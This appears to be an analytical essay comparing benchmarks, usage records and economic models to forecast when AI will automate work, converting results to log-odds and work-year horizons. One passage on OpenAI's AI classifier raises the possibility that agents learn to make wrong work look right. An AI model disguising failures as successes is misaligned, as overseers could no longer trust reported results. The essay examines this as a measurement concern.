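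Epoch AI used rubrics to score both clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and open-ended work, and models did better on the clearly defined work. Results can therefore differ with the kind of work even when the type of scoring stays the same. In the SWE-bench comparison, a stricter scorer lowered the result on the same work. Models may do better on clearly defined tasks because those tasks are easier to mark automatically and so easier to train on, but the tasks may also just be easier.

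One set of results from October 2026 can't show whether open-ended work is falling further behind. Ho tried to automate his own job earlier that year, and the models failed every task, but his results can't be combined with the October ones to measure a trend because he used different tasks and there was no common scale. He forecast that by the end of the decade AI would no longer fail all of his tasks.

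Repeating the test will show a trend only if Epoch AI keeps the tasks the same. It has already removed one, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks lowers the average. If five tasks averaged 65% and a sixth reached 100%, the overall average would be 71%, but dropping the sixth would bring it back to 65%. If Epoch AI kept removing solved tasks, the average could stay flat while AI took over one task after another.

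### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures automation more strictly. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's work on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. According to a reader's comment below the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these figures describe an earlier generation of models than Epoch AI tested.

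The percentages correspond to about six and four projects, too small a difference to show which agent was better. The true rate for the best agent could be between about 1% and 5%. The index also doesn't show how much human scoring affected the results, because no program has scored the same projects.

Progress from a low starting point is hard to see in percentage points. The table projects the 2.5% one year ahead at two rates from earlier studies: the gain on job tasks in the MIT survey, and the gain that METR's 89-day doubling time implies with a slope of −1.08.

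| Yearly gain in log-odds | Success after one year | Projects completed out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (job tasks) | 3.5% | 8 or 9 |
| 1.33 (software tasks) | 8.8% | 21 |

An increase from 6 projects to 21 would be fairly clear evidence of progress, but an increase from 6 to 8 or 9 could easily be chance. At the slower rate, it would take several years of index results to distinguish gradual improvement from none. A forecaster who saw almost the same score two years in a row could wrongly conclude that AI had stopped improving at freelance work.

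The causes of failure also suggest that progress may not be steady. In the figures quoted in the comment, about 46% of failures involved work below a professional standard, and about 36% involved incomplete or badly formed files. A program can often detect a missing or unreadable file, so companies can train models to avoid those failures the way they train them to write working code. Ugly logos and unconvincing animations are harder to detect automatically. The success rate could therefore rise quickly while companies fix the file problems, then more slowly once most of the remaining failures are poor-quality work. In that case, a forecast based on the early years would be too optimistic.

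## Records of AI use in real work

Epoch AI and the Remote Labor Index test models on real work. AI companies can also study records of the tasks that people give models in their jobs. These records come closer than any benchmark to showing how much work AI does, but the tasks change from month to month. OpenAI's researchers, for example, asked their agents for different things in October 2026 than in March, whereas METR can give an old model and a new one the same problems.

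### How OpenAI judged its agents

In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for the coding agents that its researchers had used since January. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded in each session. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, but these times were estimates, unlike most of METR's. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a true outcome, dropped the uncertain ones, and left out any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

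People intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November update used a revised method and gave the rate of success without intervention, which is a closer measure of automation.

| Estimated human time | March | October | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

The average gain over the seven months corresponds to 2.0 log-odds a year, more than five times the 0.36 on the job tasks in the MIT survey. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, implies a gain of about 1.1 log-odds a year with a slope of −1.08, or 2.3 with a slope of −2.3, so performance on OpenAI's long tasks improved about as fast as METR's trend would suggest.

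Better models may not account for all of this gain. Agents' running time rose elevenfold, to an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave several possible causes for the increase in spending, including more activity, more expensive models and changes in the software around them. If agents used more computing power on each task, some of the rise in success rate came from that extra computing, an effect that AISI limits tokens to avoid.

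### Differences between types of work

OpenAI also broke down success by type of work for August to mid-October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the rates for communication, analysis and research infrastructure. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, adds the rates for technical questions and building training environments. Some types of work in the table are broader than others.

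| Type of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves finished models | 25% |

The top and bottom rows are 2.4 log-odds apart. At the rate of improvement in the two long bands, agents would need more than a year to gain that much. Task length could explain some of the difference, since checking on a training run may take a person much less time than writing serving code. But in October, success fell by only 0.46 log-odds from the 2–4 hour band to the 4–8 hour band. If success fell by that much with each doubling of task length, serving tasks would have to be about 39 times as long as monitoring tasks to explain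 the whole gap, for example more than three hours compared with five minutes.

A single time horizon for "AI research" averages over very different kinds of work. A company that automated monitoring would still need people to write most of its serving code.

### Naam's case against the forecasts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used these records to argue that influential forecasts overstate what AI can do. He criticized AI 2027, a 2025 scenario that predicted extremely fast progress, and extensions of METR's chart, among others. He estimated that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for failures caused by faulty tools.

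Naam estimated the benchmark horizons using a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's capability index. These estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's horizons and 41 times longer than Google's. The gap for AI 2027 was more than a hundredfold.

Extrapolating a 33-fold gap from 16 minutes gives a benchmark horizon of nearly nine hours. The highest value Naam cites from METR's 80% chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes, even though Mythos Preview is the older system.

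According to Naam, METR had expected some of this gap, because it thought an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster than the people it timed. At that upper limit, a task would count as ten hours on METR's scale and one hour on OpenAI's. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to 3.3-fold, or less than two doublings.

Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap, which is only seven doublings. His argument about future progress therefore depends on a second claim, that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the delay between benchmarks and real work is getting longer. All the evidence about growth comes from OpenAI, because Google published figures for only one period.

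### What the longer tasks imply

The gains on long tasks appear at first to contradict Naam. If the slope is fixed, the 50% and 80% horizons grow by the same factor, and OpenAI's gains would have made both several times longer.

To work out the size of the effect, one can treat each band as a single task length, about 2.8 hours for the first and 5.7 for the second, and fit a logistic curve to the success rates. The slope can either differ between March and October or be kept the same in both months.

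| Assumption | Horizon | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope may change (−2.3, then −1.5) | 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| Slope stays at −1.9 | 50% | 37 minutes | 150 minutes | 4.1 times |
| | 80% | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 4.1 times |

If the slope is fixed, the 80% horizon doubled about every three and a half months, almost exactly matching METR's latest trend. If the slope changes, the horizon doubled about every 19 months, and Naam is right that real work fell far behind. His estimate of 16 minutes matches the October value under this second assumption, but partly by luck, because he adjusted the success rates and the table uses unadjusted ones.

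The two assumptions fit the published rates almost equally well. A fixed slope gives 22% and 14% for March, when the actual rates were 23% and 13%, and 47% and 34% for October, when they were 46% and 35%. Whether the 80% horizon barely moved or quadrupled therefore depends on errors of 1.5 percentage points or less. Both 80% horizons are also far below two hours, where the two bands contain no data.

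Success rates on short tasks would settle whether the slope changed. For 15-minute tasks, the changing slope implies a rise from 77% to 81% between March and October, while the fixed slope implies a rise from 68% to 87%. OpenAI's September post reports only that success generally increased across several task lengths between January and July. If Naam's estimates of the 80% horizon are correct, the log-odds of success rose much less for short tasks than for long ones, and a curve with a fixed slope does not fit these records.

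The equation would then need another term that lets the slope change with the date. It would also no longer give a single doubling time, because the 50% horizon would double in about five months and the 80% horizon in 19. In earlier results, by contrast, METR's 50% and 80% horizons grew at nearly the same pace over the long run, and the slope in the MIT survey hardly changed between older and newer models.

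Taken literally, though, the changing slope implies that the newer agents do worse than the older ones on tasks shorter than about eight minutes, where the March and October curves cross. That could happen if researchers had started to give agents harder short tasks. More likely, a line through two points is unreliable when extended to tasks a twentieth as long as the shorter of the two, and the real growth of the 80% horizon lies between the two estimates.

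Naam's four-month window also makes his claim hard to test. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the 80% horizon should have grown about 2.2-fold from June to October. With a slope of −1.5, success on tasks at the June horizon would rise from 80% to 87%. A modest change in what researchers delegated could hide a seven-point gain.

Impossible requests can't explain slow growth if their share stays the same. If 10% of researchers' requests are impossible for agents, agents must succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. This shortens the 80% horizon in both months, but with a fixed slope the horizon still grows by the same factor. Growth slows only if the share of impossible requests rises, for instance because researchers trust better agents with vaguer instructions.

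### The forecasters' side

Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, drew one of the charts Naam disputes, in which he estimates that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He had already answered part of Naam's argument in an earlier post, where he accepted that none of METR's tasks is as messy as novel research. But AI had improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy tasks, so he inferred that it would manage messy work too, only later.

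Todd's answer holds if the 33-fold gap stays constant, but not if it widens. To rule out a widening gap, he would have to show that success on real requests rises in parallel with success on benchmarks, which METR's automatically scored tasks can't establish. Naam also acknowledges that AI 2027 had warned that benchmark and real task times could differ greatly.

*Comments on “AI 2027”* quotes a contributor, Eli, who had seen less real-world impact than he expected from progress on easily evaluated tasks. He suggested that models might keep improving on checkable tasks largely through trial and error, which helps less when a task is vague. OpenAI's breakdown is only partly consistent with this. Serving code had the lowest success rate even though it is fairly easy to test, and communication had one of the highest even though it is hard to mark automatically.

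thezvi, however, concludes that AI is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, based on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of this acceleration.

Naam and thezvi are comparing AI 2027 with different things, since an index of capability can rise quickly while agents still fail on many medium-length requests. Agents can also speed up research long before they are reliable. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success and spends 20 minutes writing the request and checking the result. Even if failed attempts are useless, the researcher saves an average of 63 minutes. The 80% horizon doesn't measure this benefit, and OpenAI's researchers evidently don't require 80% reliability, since they keep delegating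 tasks that agents fail more than half the time.

The saving depends on people spotting failures quickly. According to TechRadar, work that agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. In OpenAI's survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months. That shows how highly researchers value the agents, but METR's experiment found that experienced developers can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down.

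### Anthropic's estimates from conversations

Anthropic used its records to estimate time saved instead of success. Claude read 100,000 conversations from the company's chat service and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it had taken with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI reduced the time by about 80%.

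The 1.4 hours describes only the tasks people brought to Claude and has no success rate attached, so it is not a time horizon comparable to Naam's 16 minutes. Management tasks averaged about two hours and food preparation tasks about half an hour, which reflects what managers and cooks ask for as much as what Claude can do.

Time savings also varied widely. Users developed teaching materials in 11 minutes that Claude estimated would otherwise take 4.5 hours, a saving of 96%. Compiling information from reports took about 95% less time, while checking diagnostic images took only 20% less, probably because experts already do it quickly.

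These savings are larger than those in randomized experiments. Merali's translators saved 31%, and Anthropic lists earlier trials in various fields that found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, along with some losses. The gap may be mainly because Anthropic could not see what people did outside the chat. An 80% saving cuts an 84-minute task to 17 minutes, but if the user then spends 20 minutes checking and correcting the answer, the saving falls to 56%.

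This matters a lot for Anthropic's projection that universal adoption of then-current AI would raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. The calculation uses the logarithm of the ratio between task times without and with AI. Adding 20 minutes to the time with AI on the average task would halve that logarithm, and a similar correction across all tasks would halve the projected gain. However, Anthropic also made two assumptions that lower the estimate, namely that AI brings no benefit on tasks missing from its sample and that the models don't improve.

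Anthropic checked Claude's time estimates in two ways. It first compared estimates from differently worded prompts, which correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate. To test accuracy, Anthropic used 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given only the title and description of each task, and its estimates correlated with the actual times at 0.46, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. Claude's estimates therefore accounted for about a fifth of the variation in actual times, and the developers' estimates for almost half.

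Claude also tended to overestimate how long short tasks take and underestimate long ones. If OpenAI's time estimates had the same tendency, a task labelled as 16 minutes would take a person less time than that, and the true 80% horizon would be shorter than Naam calculated. OpenAI's estimates may be better because they draw on full sessions, which contain more information than short descriptions.

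### Who chooses the tasks and who grades them

People give AI the work they expect it to do well, so success rates from usage records are usually higher than AI's success rate would be across all work. Suppose OpenAI's researchers delegate half of their 2–4 hour tasks to agents, and the agents complete 46% of the delegated tasks. If the agents would complete only 10% of the other half, their success rate across all the tasks would be 28%.

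This bias would be a minor problem if it were constant, but it shifts because people change what they delegate as models improve. OpenAI warned about this in November, and the effect can go in either direction. The example below uses the October success rates for monitoring and serving code, with invented rates for March.

| | Monitoring | Serving code | Share of monitoring | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
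| March | 70% | 15% | 80% | 59% |
| October | 79% | 25% | 50% | 52% |

Agents became better at both kinds of work, but their overall success rate fell because researchers trusted them with more of the hard kind. A similar shift could explain a stagnant 80% horizon on short tasks. If researchers instead learned to avoid the tasks agents fail at, so that monitoring rose from 50% to 80% of the mix, the October agents' overall success rate would rise from 52% to 68% without any improvement in the models.

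OpenAI's September post contains some evidence on how the mix of work changed. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. Agents later had their highest success rates on these two kinds of work, so the shift probably raised the average success rate. But according to the post, tasks also became longer and higher-level, which may have lowered success within each length band. Naam's adjustment for ambiguous and impossible requests does not remove either effect.

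Using a model to judge success adds another uncertainty, because the classifier may pass more failures if agents get better at making wrong work look right. If agents truly succeeded on 15% of tasks in both months, and the classifier wrongly passed 10% of the failures in March and 25% in October, the measured rate would rise from 24% to 36%. Nothing suggests that errors grew this much at OpenAI, but readers can't rule it out unless the classifier's judgments are compared with those of the researchers who made the requests. Leaving out uncertain outcomes also favours work that is easy to check, the same bias Naam sees in benchmarks.

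Anthropic avoids part of the delegation problem by measuring the share of all its AI research work that Claude "led", weighted by the time people spend on it. This share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. Tasks that nobody delegates lower this share but are left out of OpenAI's success rate. However, the share can rise because staff delegate more, even if the model stays the same.

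OpenAI could use data it already has to separate the effect of better agents on the success rate from the effect of different requests. It could recalculate October's success rate using March's mix of task types and lengths, which would remove the effect in the table above. For a stronger test, it could give October's agents a sample of March's requests, with the code and files as they were when the requests were made, and have researchers grade the old and new results without knowing which agent produced them.

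## What each measure implies for automation dates

The studies so far report progress as doubling times, percentage points, minutes saved and index points, which makes their forecasts hard to compare. One unit they can all be converted to is the yearly gain in log-odds of success on tasks of a fixed length. The conversions and dates below are illustrative. The dates assume that recent rates continue, so they show how much the choice of measure changes a forecast rather than when automation will happen.

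### Yearly gains in log-odds

For a time horizon, the yearly gain in log-odds of success is the absolute value of the slope times 0.301, divided by the doubling time in years. The calculation for OpenAI's records doesn't require a slope because they give the change in log-odds directly. Success on the two longer bands of tasks rose by an average of 1.17 log-odds in seven months.

| Evidence | Doubling time | Arithmetic | Gain in log-odds a year | Time for success to rise from 50% to 90% |
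|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job tasks in the MIT survey | 2.7 months | 0.301 × 0.27 / 0.225 | 0.36 | 6.1 years |
| METR's software tasks, long-run trend | 7 months | 0.301 × 1.08 / 0.583 | 0.56 | 3.9 years |
| METR's software tasks, latest trend | 3.6 months | 0.301 × 1.08 / 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.0 years |
| OpenAI's records of agent use | No single value | 1.17 × 12 / 7 | 2.0 | 1.1 years |

The MIT survey has the shortest doubling time but the slowest gain in log-odds. A forecaster who ranked these kinds of work by doubling time would expect AI to master office tasks first, but ranking them by log-odds would put office tasks last.

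This order doesn't depend on the exact slopes. With METR's steeper slope of −2.3, its two trends become 1.2 and 2.3 log-odds a year. The best models in the MIT survey gained 0.41 a year in the researchers' own fit, which is still the lowest figure. Timing doesn't explain the gap. The MIT data end with models from August 2025, but METR's doubling time for 2024 and 2025 already implied a gain of 1.3 a year.

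A one-unit gain in log-odds can represent different amounts of work. In OpenAI's records, a gain may partly reflect more computing power per task or a change in what researchers delegated.

### From a work week to a work year

Faisal reports that the best models can finish software tasks of about one work week, or 40 hours. A work year is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings. The table starts from November 2026 and assumes that the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon. The middle row uses a doubling time that *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) calculates from METR's data.

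| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours | 80% horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (latest trend) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 129 days (trend since 2023) | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 7 months (trend for 2019–2025) | Early 2030 | Early 2032 |

The tenfold ratio is a compromise between METR's curves for single models, which imply a ratio of about 4, and the pooled slope of −1.08, which implies 19. With the latest doubling time, the 80% date would be early 2029 at a ratio of 4 and late 2029 at a ratio of 19. With the seven-month doubling time, it would be spring 2031 at a ratio of 4 and late summer 2032 at a ratio of 19.

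An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the trend. If the true horizon today is 20 hours instead of 40, every date comes one doubling time later, or 3.6 to 7 months. Choosing the long-run trend over the latest one moves the 50% date by 19 months.

Using data on real requests changes the dates much more. Naam estimated that OpenAI's agents had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026. That horizon would have to double 12.9 times to reach 2,000 hours.

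| Doubling time | 80% horizon on OpenAI's real requests reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Late summer 2030 |
| 7 months | Spring 2034 |
| 19 months | Early 2047 |

The 19-month figure comes from a curve fitted to only two points for each month, so 2047 is not a serious forecast. But OpenAI's published success rates fit that curve about as well as they fit a curve with a doubling time of three and a half months, so the same records are consistent with both 2030 and 2047.

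A work-year horizon may also be the wrong target. Cotra suggests that if long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks should make progress on projects of any size. If "consistently" means 80% of the time and the tenfold ratio holds, agents would reach this point in early 2028 with the latest doubling time and in mid-2029 with the seven-month one. Cotra doubts that breaking projects down this way will fully work.

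None of these calculations can give a date for work on which success is still zero, such as designing useful AI evaluations.

### Dates from success rates

In the MIT survey, success on 1.5-hour tasks reached about 70% in late 2025. If the log-odds of success rise by 0.36 a year from there, the dates are as follows.

| Success rate | Further log-odds needed | Years after late 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
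| 80% | 0.54 | 1.5 | Spring 2027 |
| 90% | 1.35 | 3.7 | Mid-2029 |
| 95% | 2.10 | 5.8 | Mid-2031 |
| 99% | 3.75 | 10.4 | Early 2036 |

Going from a 90% success rate to 99% takes almost seven years, nearly twice as long as going from 70% to 90%. An employer who tolerates one bad answer in ten could therefore automate these tasks years before an employer who tolerates only one in a hundred.

A time horizon calculated from the same survey would give a very different impression. With the slope of −0.31 for the best models, 70% success on 1.5-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of about 800 hours in late 2025. At 2.7 months per doubling, the horizon would have reached a work year by early 2026. METR's software horizon, by contrast, was about 12 hours in February 2026. The survey contained almost no tasks longer than five days, and the models could answer in no more than 700 words, so the 800-hour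 figure is very weak evidence of whether AI could do months of work.

Mertens and colleagues base their own forecast on success rates. They project that by 2030, the best models will complete most of the survey's tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88–97% of the time, depending on task length. The projections are 85–96% for work as good as an average worker's and 78–91% for work that is better than that.

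In the second quarter of 2024, the best models' estimated success rates ranged from 44% on the longest tasks to 67% on the shortest. If the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year, these rates would reach 90% and 96% six years later.

Mertens and colleagues also extend the trend to 2035, when it reaches near-perfect success at average-worker quality, but this projection is much more uncertain. They describe their projections as an upper bound because they expect progress may slow. All the projections concern written tasks that come with the necessary information. AI may reach 90% success much later on tasks where an employee first has to find that information in emails or old files.

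### What other forecasts count as automation

Some forecasts start from computing power instead of test results. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) simulates how AI affects the economy, using effective compute as its input. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. With more of it for training and running them, AI systems can automate a larger share of tasks and do more of each automated task. Automation raises output, and part of the additional output goes back into AI.

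Users of *GATE* can set how much effective compute full automation requires, and this assumption strongly affects the date. With effective compute growing tenfold every year, full automation would arrive in three years if it required a thousand times today's amount, and in six if it required a million times. Growth varies in the simulation because higher output speeds up investment, while the difficulty of building chip factories and data centres slows it down. Users can't yet determine from tests of current models whether a thousand or a million is the better choice.

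The share of tasks automated also differs from the average success rate. With a success rate of 50%, an employer can hand over half of the tasks only if AI consistently passes or consistently fails each one. METR's repeated runs suggest that this is mostly true of software tasks.

*GATE* leaves out detail to keep its model manageable. It omits the supply and quality of training data, treats algorithmic progress as a single quantity, and uses a fixed list of tasks that doesn't distinguish manual from mental work. It covers only two extremes for displaced workers, who either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labour force. It is therefore more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting an automation date.

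The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, relies on time horizons. According to Naam, that scenario and the more recent forecasts by the project's leaders predict a singularity, a point when AI progress becomes extremely fast, fairly soon. He also writes that influential forecasts predict that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that would take people years. For the 50% horizon to grow from 40 hours to two work years by the end of 2027, it would have to double every two months, almost twice as fast as METR's latest trend.

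Another forecast uses the share of a company's research that AI leads. thezvi quotes Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. Claude's share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, a gain of at least 3.5 log-odds in six months, which is more than three times the rate in OpenAI's records. If Claude's pace continued, its share would pass 90% in early 2027, earlier than Todd suggests.

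Better models are unlikely to explain all of such a fast rise, because the share also grows as staff delegate more work to Claude. Growth from delegation can be very fast at first, but it ends once staff have delegated everything Claude can handle.

### From time saved to national productivity

Merali doesn't predict when AI will automate any particular task. He uses his experiment to estimate that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% in a decade, with a formula from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* by the economist Daron Acemoglu (2024). The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, which states that a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's size:

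productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × cost saving on those tasks × labour's share of costs

Acemoglu's calculation also includes the share of exposed tasks that are worth automating. Merali assumes they all are, because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. He keeps Acemoglu's figures of 19.9% for exposed tasks and 57% for labour's share of costs, but replaces the 27% cost saving.

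Merali starts from the 81% rise in earnings per minute, which he interprets as AI making workers 1.81 times as productive. He then assumes that newer models reduce task time by 8% a year and takes the fifth year as typical of the decade. This makes workers 1.813 / 0.92^5, or 2.75, times as productive, a gain of 175%:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9%

The 175% is a productivity gain, but the formula takes a cost saving. The two are almost equal for small changes but very different for large ones. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36% of the original time, so the saving is 64% and the formula gives 7.2%. It can't give 20% for any saving, because even if AI made all the labour on the exposed tasks free, the gain would be only 0.199 × 0.57, or 11.3%.

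In Merali's defence, Hulten's theorem is only approximate for large changes, and a simple cost saving leaves out the extra work people would buy at a lower price. Anthropic's method, which uses the logarithm of the time ratio, allows for some of this. For a ratio of 2.75, the gain would be 11.5%, still much less than 20%.

Merali's use of the fifth year has the opposite effect. To calculate the productivity gain over ten years, he would need the saving in the tenth year, which would be 76%. The formula would then give 8.6%.

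The starting figure also matters, because the 81% depends heavily on the fastest participants. The table keeps Merali's shares and fifth-year approach but changes the cost saving.

| Basis for the cost saving | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| 81% more earnings per minute, then 8% less time each year | 64% | 7.2% |
| 9% less time per task, then 8% less each year | 40% | 4.5% |
| 9% less time per task, then 4% less each year | 26% | 2.9% |
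| Acemoglu's 27%, with no further progress | 27% | 3.1% |

If the experiment's 9% average time saving is the better starting point and models improve at half the rate Merali estimated, his method gives a slightly lower estimate than Acemoglu's 27% figure does.

### Costs and partial automation

A model that can do a task may still cost too much to use. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much automation is worth the cost to a company. It starts from the diminishing returns in scaling laws, which mean that good accuracy may be fairly cheap but near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more. When a further improvement costs more than the wages it saves, the company should stop and leave the remaining work to people.

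Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on wages for a task. An AI system that handles 90% of the work costs $5,000 a year, and each halving of the share it can't handle doubles that cost.

| Share of work AI handles | Cost of AI | Wages for the rest | Total for one company | Total per company if 100 share the AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2,500 | $20,000 | $22,500 | $20,025 |
| 90% | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $10,050 |
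| 93% | $7,100 | $7,000 | $14,100 | $7,071 |
| 99% | $50,000 | $1,000 | $51,000 | $1,500 |
| 99.9% | $500,000 | $100 | $500,100 | $5,100 |

If the company pays for the system alone, automating 93% of the work is cheapest. AI would have to become about seven times cheaper before automating 99% cost less. But if 100 companies share the cost of one system, 99% is already the cheapest option in the table. The way companies buy AI can therefore matter as much as years of technical progress.

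Li and colleagues tested this idea on computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. They covered 420 tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 experts, partly to learn how accurate the work had to be. For companies that develop their own systems, only work accounting for about 11% of the pay for these tasks was worth automating, mostly through partial automation. The share rose sharply when all companies doing the same task could use one system.

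The 11% doesn't apply directly to language models, because many companies already share them. But the corrected gain of 7.2% depends heavily on Merali's assumption that automation always pays. If only 11% of exposed tasks were worth automating, the gain would fall to 0.8%.

Partial automation also changes what an automation date means. At the MIT survey's rate, success on 1.5-hour tasks would reach the example's 93% in about August 2030 and 99% in 2036. A company might then use AI for most of the work from 2030 and never find it worthwhile to automate the rest. A forecast of full automation would miss most of the change in that company's workforce.

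The example leaves out the cost of checking. If someone had to spend a fifth of the original time looking for failures, partial automation would cost another $20,000 a year. A more expensive system that needed no checking could then be cheaper overall. Whether partial automation lasts therefore depends on how easily people can spot the model's mistakes.

Malo and colleagues list similar costs for companies that could build their own software instead of buying it. Besides writing the software, a company has to test, host and maintain it, move its data over, and bear the risk of failure. A longer time horizon should make writing the software cheaper, but may not reduce the other costs. If writing is half the total cost of building, making it free would at most halve that total.

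So far, buyers' decisions have changed less than the models' capabilities. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. But purchased software's share of US investment rose, and installations of the commercial programs they tracked grew. Malo and colleagues therefore present their extension of the 129-day trend as a projection of what agents could do, not a forecast of when customers will switch.

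METR has begun to include cost in its measurements. According to The Decoder, its new expenditure horizon is the point at which an agent becomes more expensive than a person. This helps a lot in assessing work that agents do alone, but little in assessing how much they speed up researchers who use them as assistants.

Fully automating a task doesn't necessarily eliminate a job. Mertens and colleagues point out that many jobs combine written work with physical or personal tasks, so employers may reorganize those jobs instead of eliminating them. Wages could rise or fall, depending on how much expertise the automated tasks required and how they fit with the rest of the job.

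### Whether the rates will stay constant

All the dates above assume a constant rate, and this assumption matters more the further ahead the target is. The table shows what happens if each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the previous one, starting from 3.6 months.

| Target | Each doubling 10% faster | Constant | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours at 50% on METR's tasks | Spring 2028 | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 |
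| 2,000 hours at 80% on OpenAI's requests | Early 2029 | Late summer 2030 | Early 2034 |

The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staffing and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that the pace had doubled relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. This finding applies only to well-defined tasks.

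Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. According to Infobae, METR also acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger. For example, if an index rose 8 points a year in a slow period and now rises 15, progress looks almost twice as fast, but if 11 points a year was normal, the speed-up is only about 1.4 times.

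The next table applies different speed-ups to the job tasks in the MIT survey, starting from 70% success in late 2025. Applying these speed-ups to job tasks is generous, because METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers.

| Speed-up | Gain in log-odds a year | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | Mid-2029 | Early 2036 |
| 1.4 times | 0.50 | Mid-2028 | Early 2033 |
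| 2 times | 0.72 | August 2027 | Late 2030 |
| 3 times | 1.08 | Early 2027 | Early 2029 |

Applying the speed-up to METR's time horizons requires more care because it might count the same acceleration twice. The latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is already about half the long-run figure of seven months, so it may include much of the speed-up. Halving it again to 1.8 months would bring the forecast date for a work-year horizon forward from mid-2028 to autumn 2027.

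The future pace of progress depends partly on what is causing the current acceleration. METR attributed most of it to AI helping with research, although it thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025. If better models speed up the development of their successors, the pace could keep rising. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

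In a response quoted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He noted its conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He also defended the decision to withhold much of the evidence, arguing that the evidence could show other companies how to go faster.

Limits on compute are the main argument for a slowdown. Mertens and colleagues note that the training compute of the best models has grown by several orders of magnitude and that further growth may become too expensive. They also cite physical limits on better hardware and signs that algorithmic progress is slowing.

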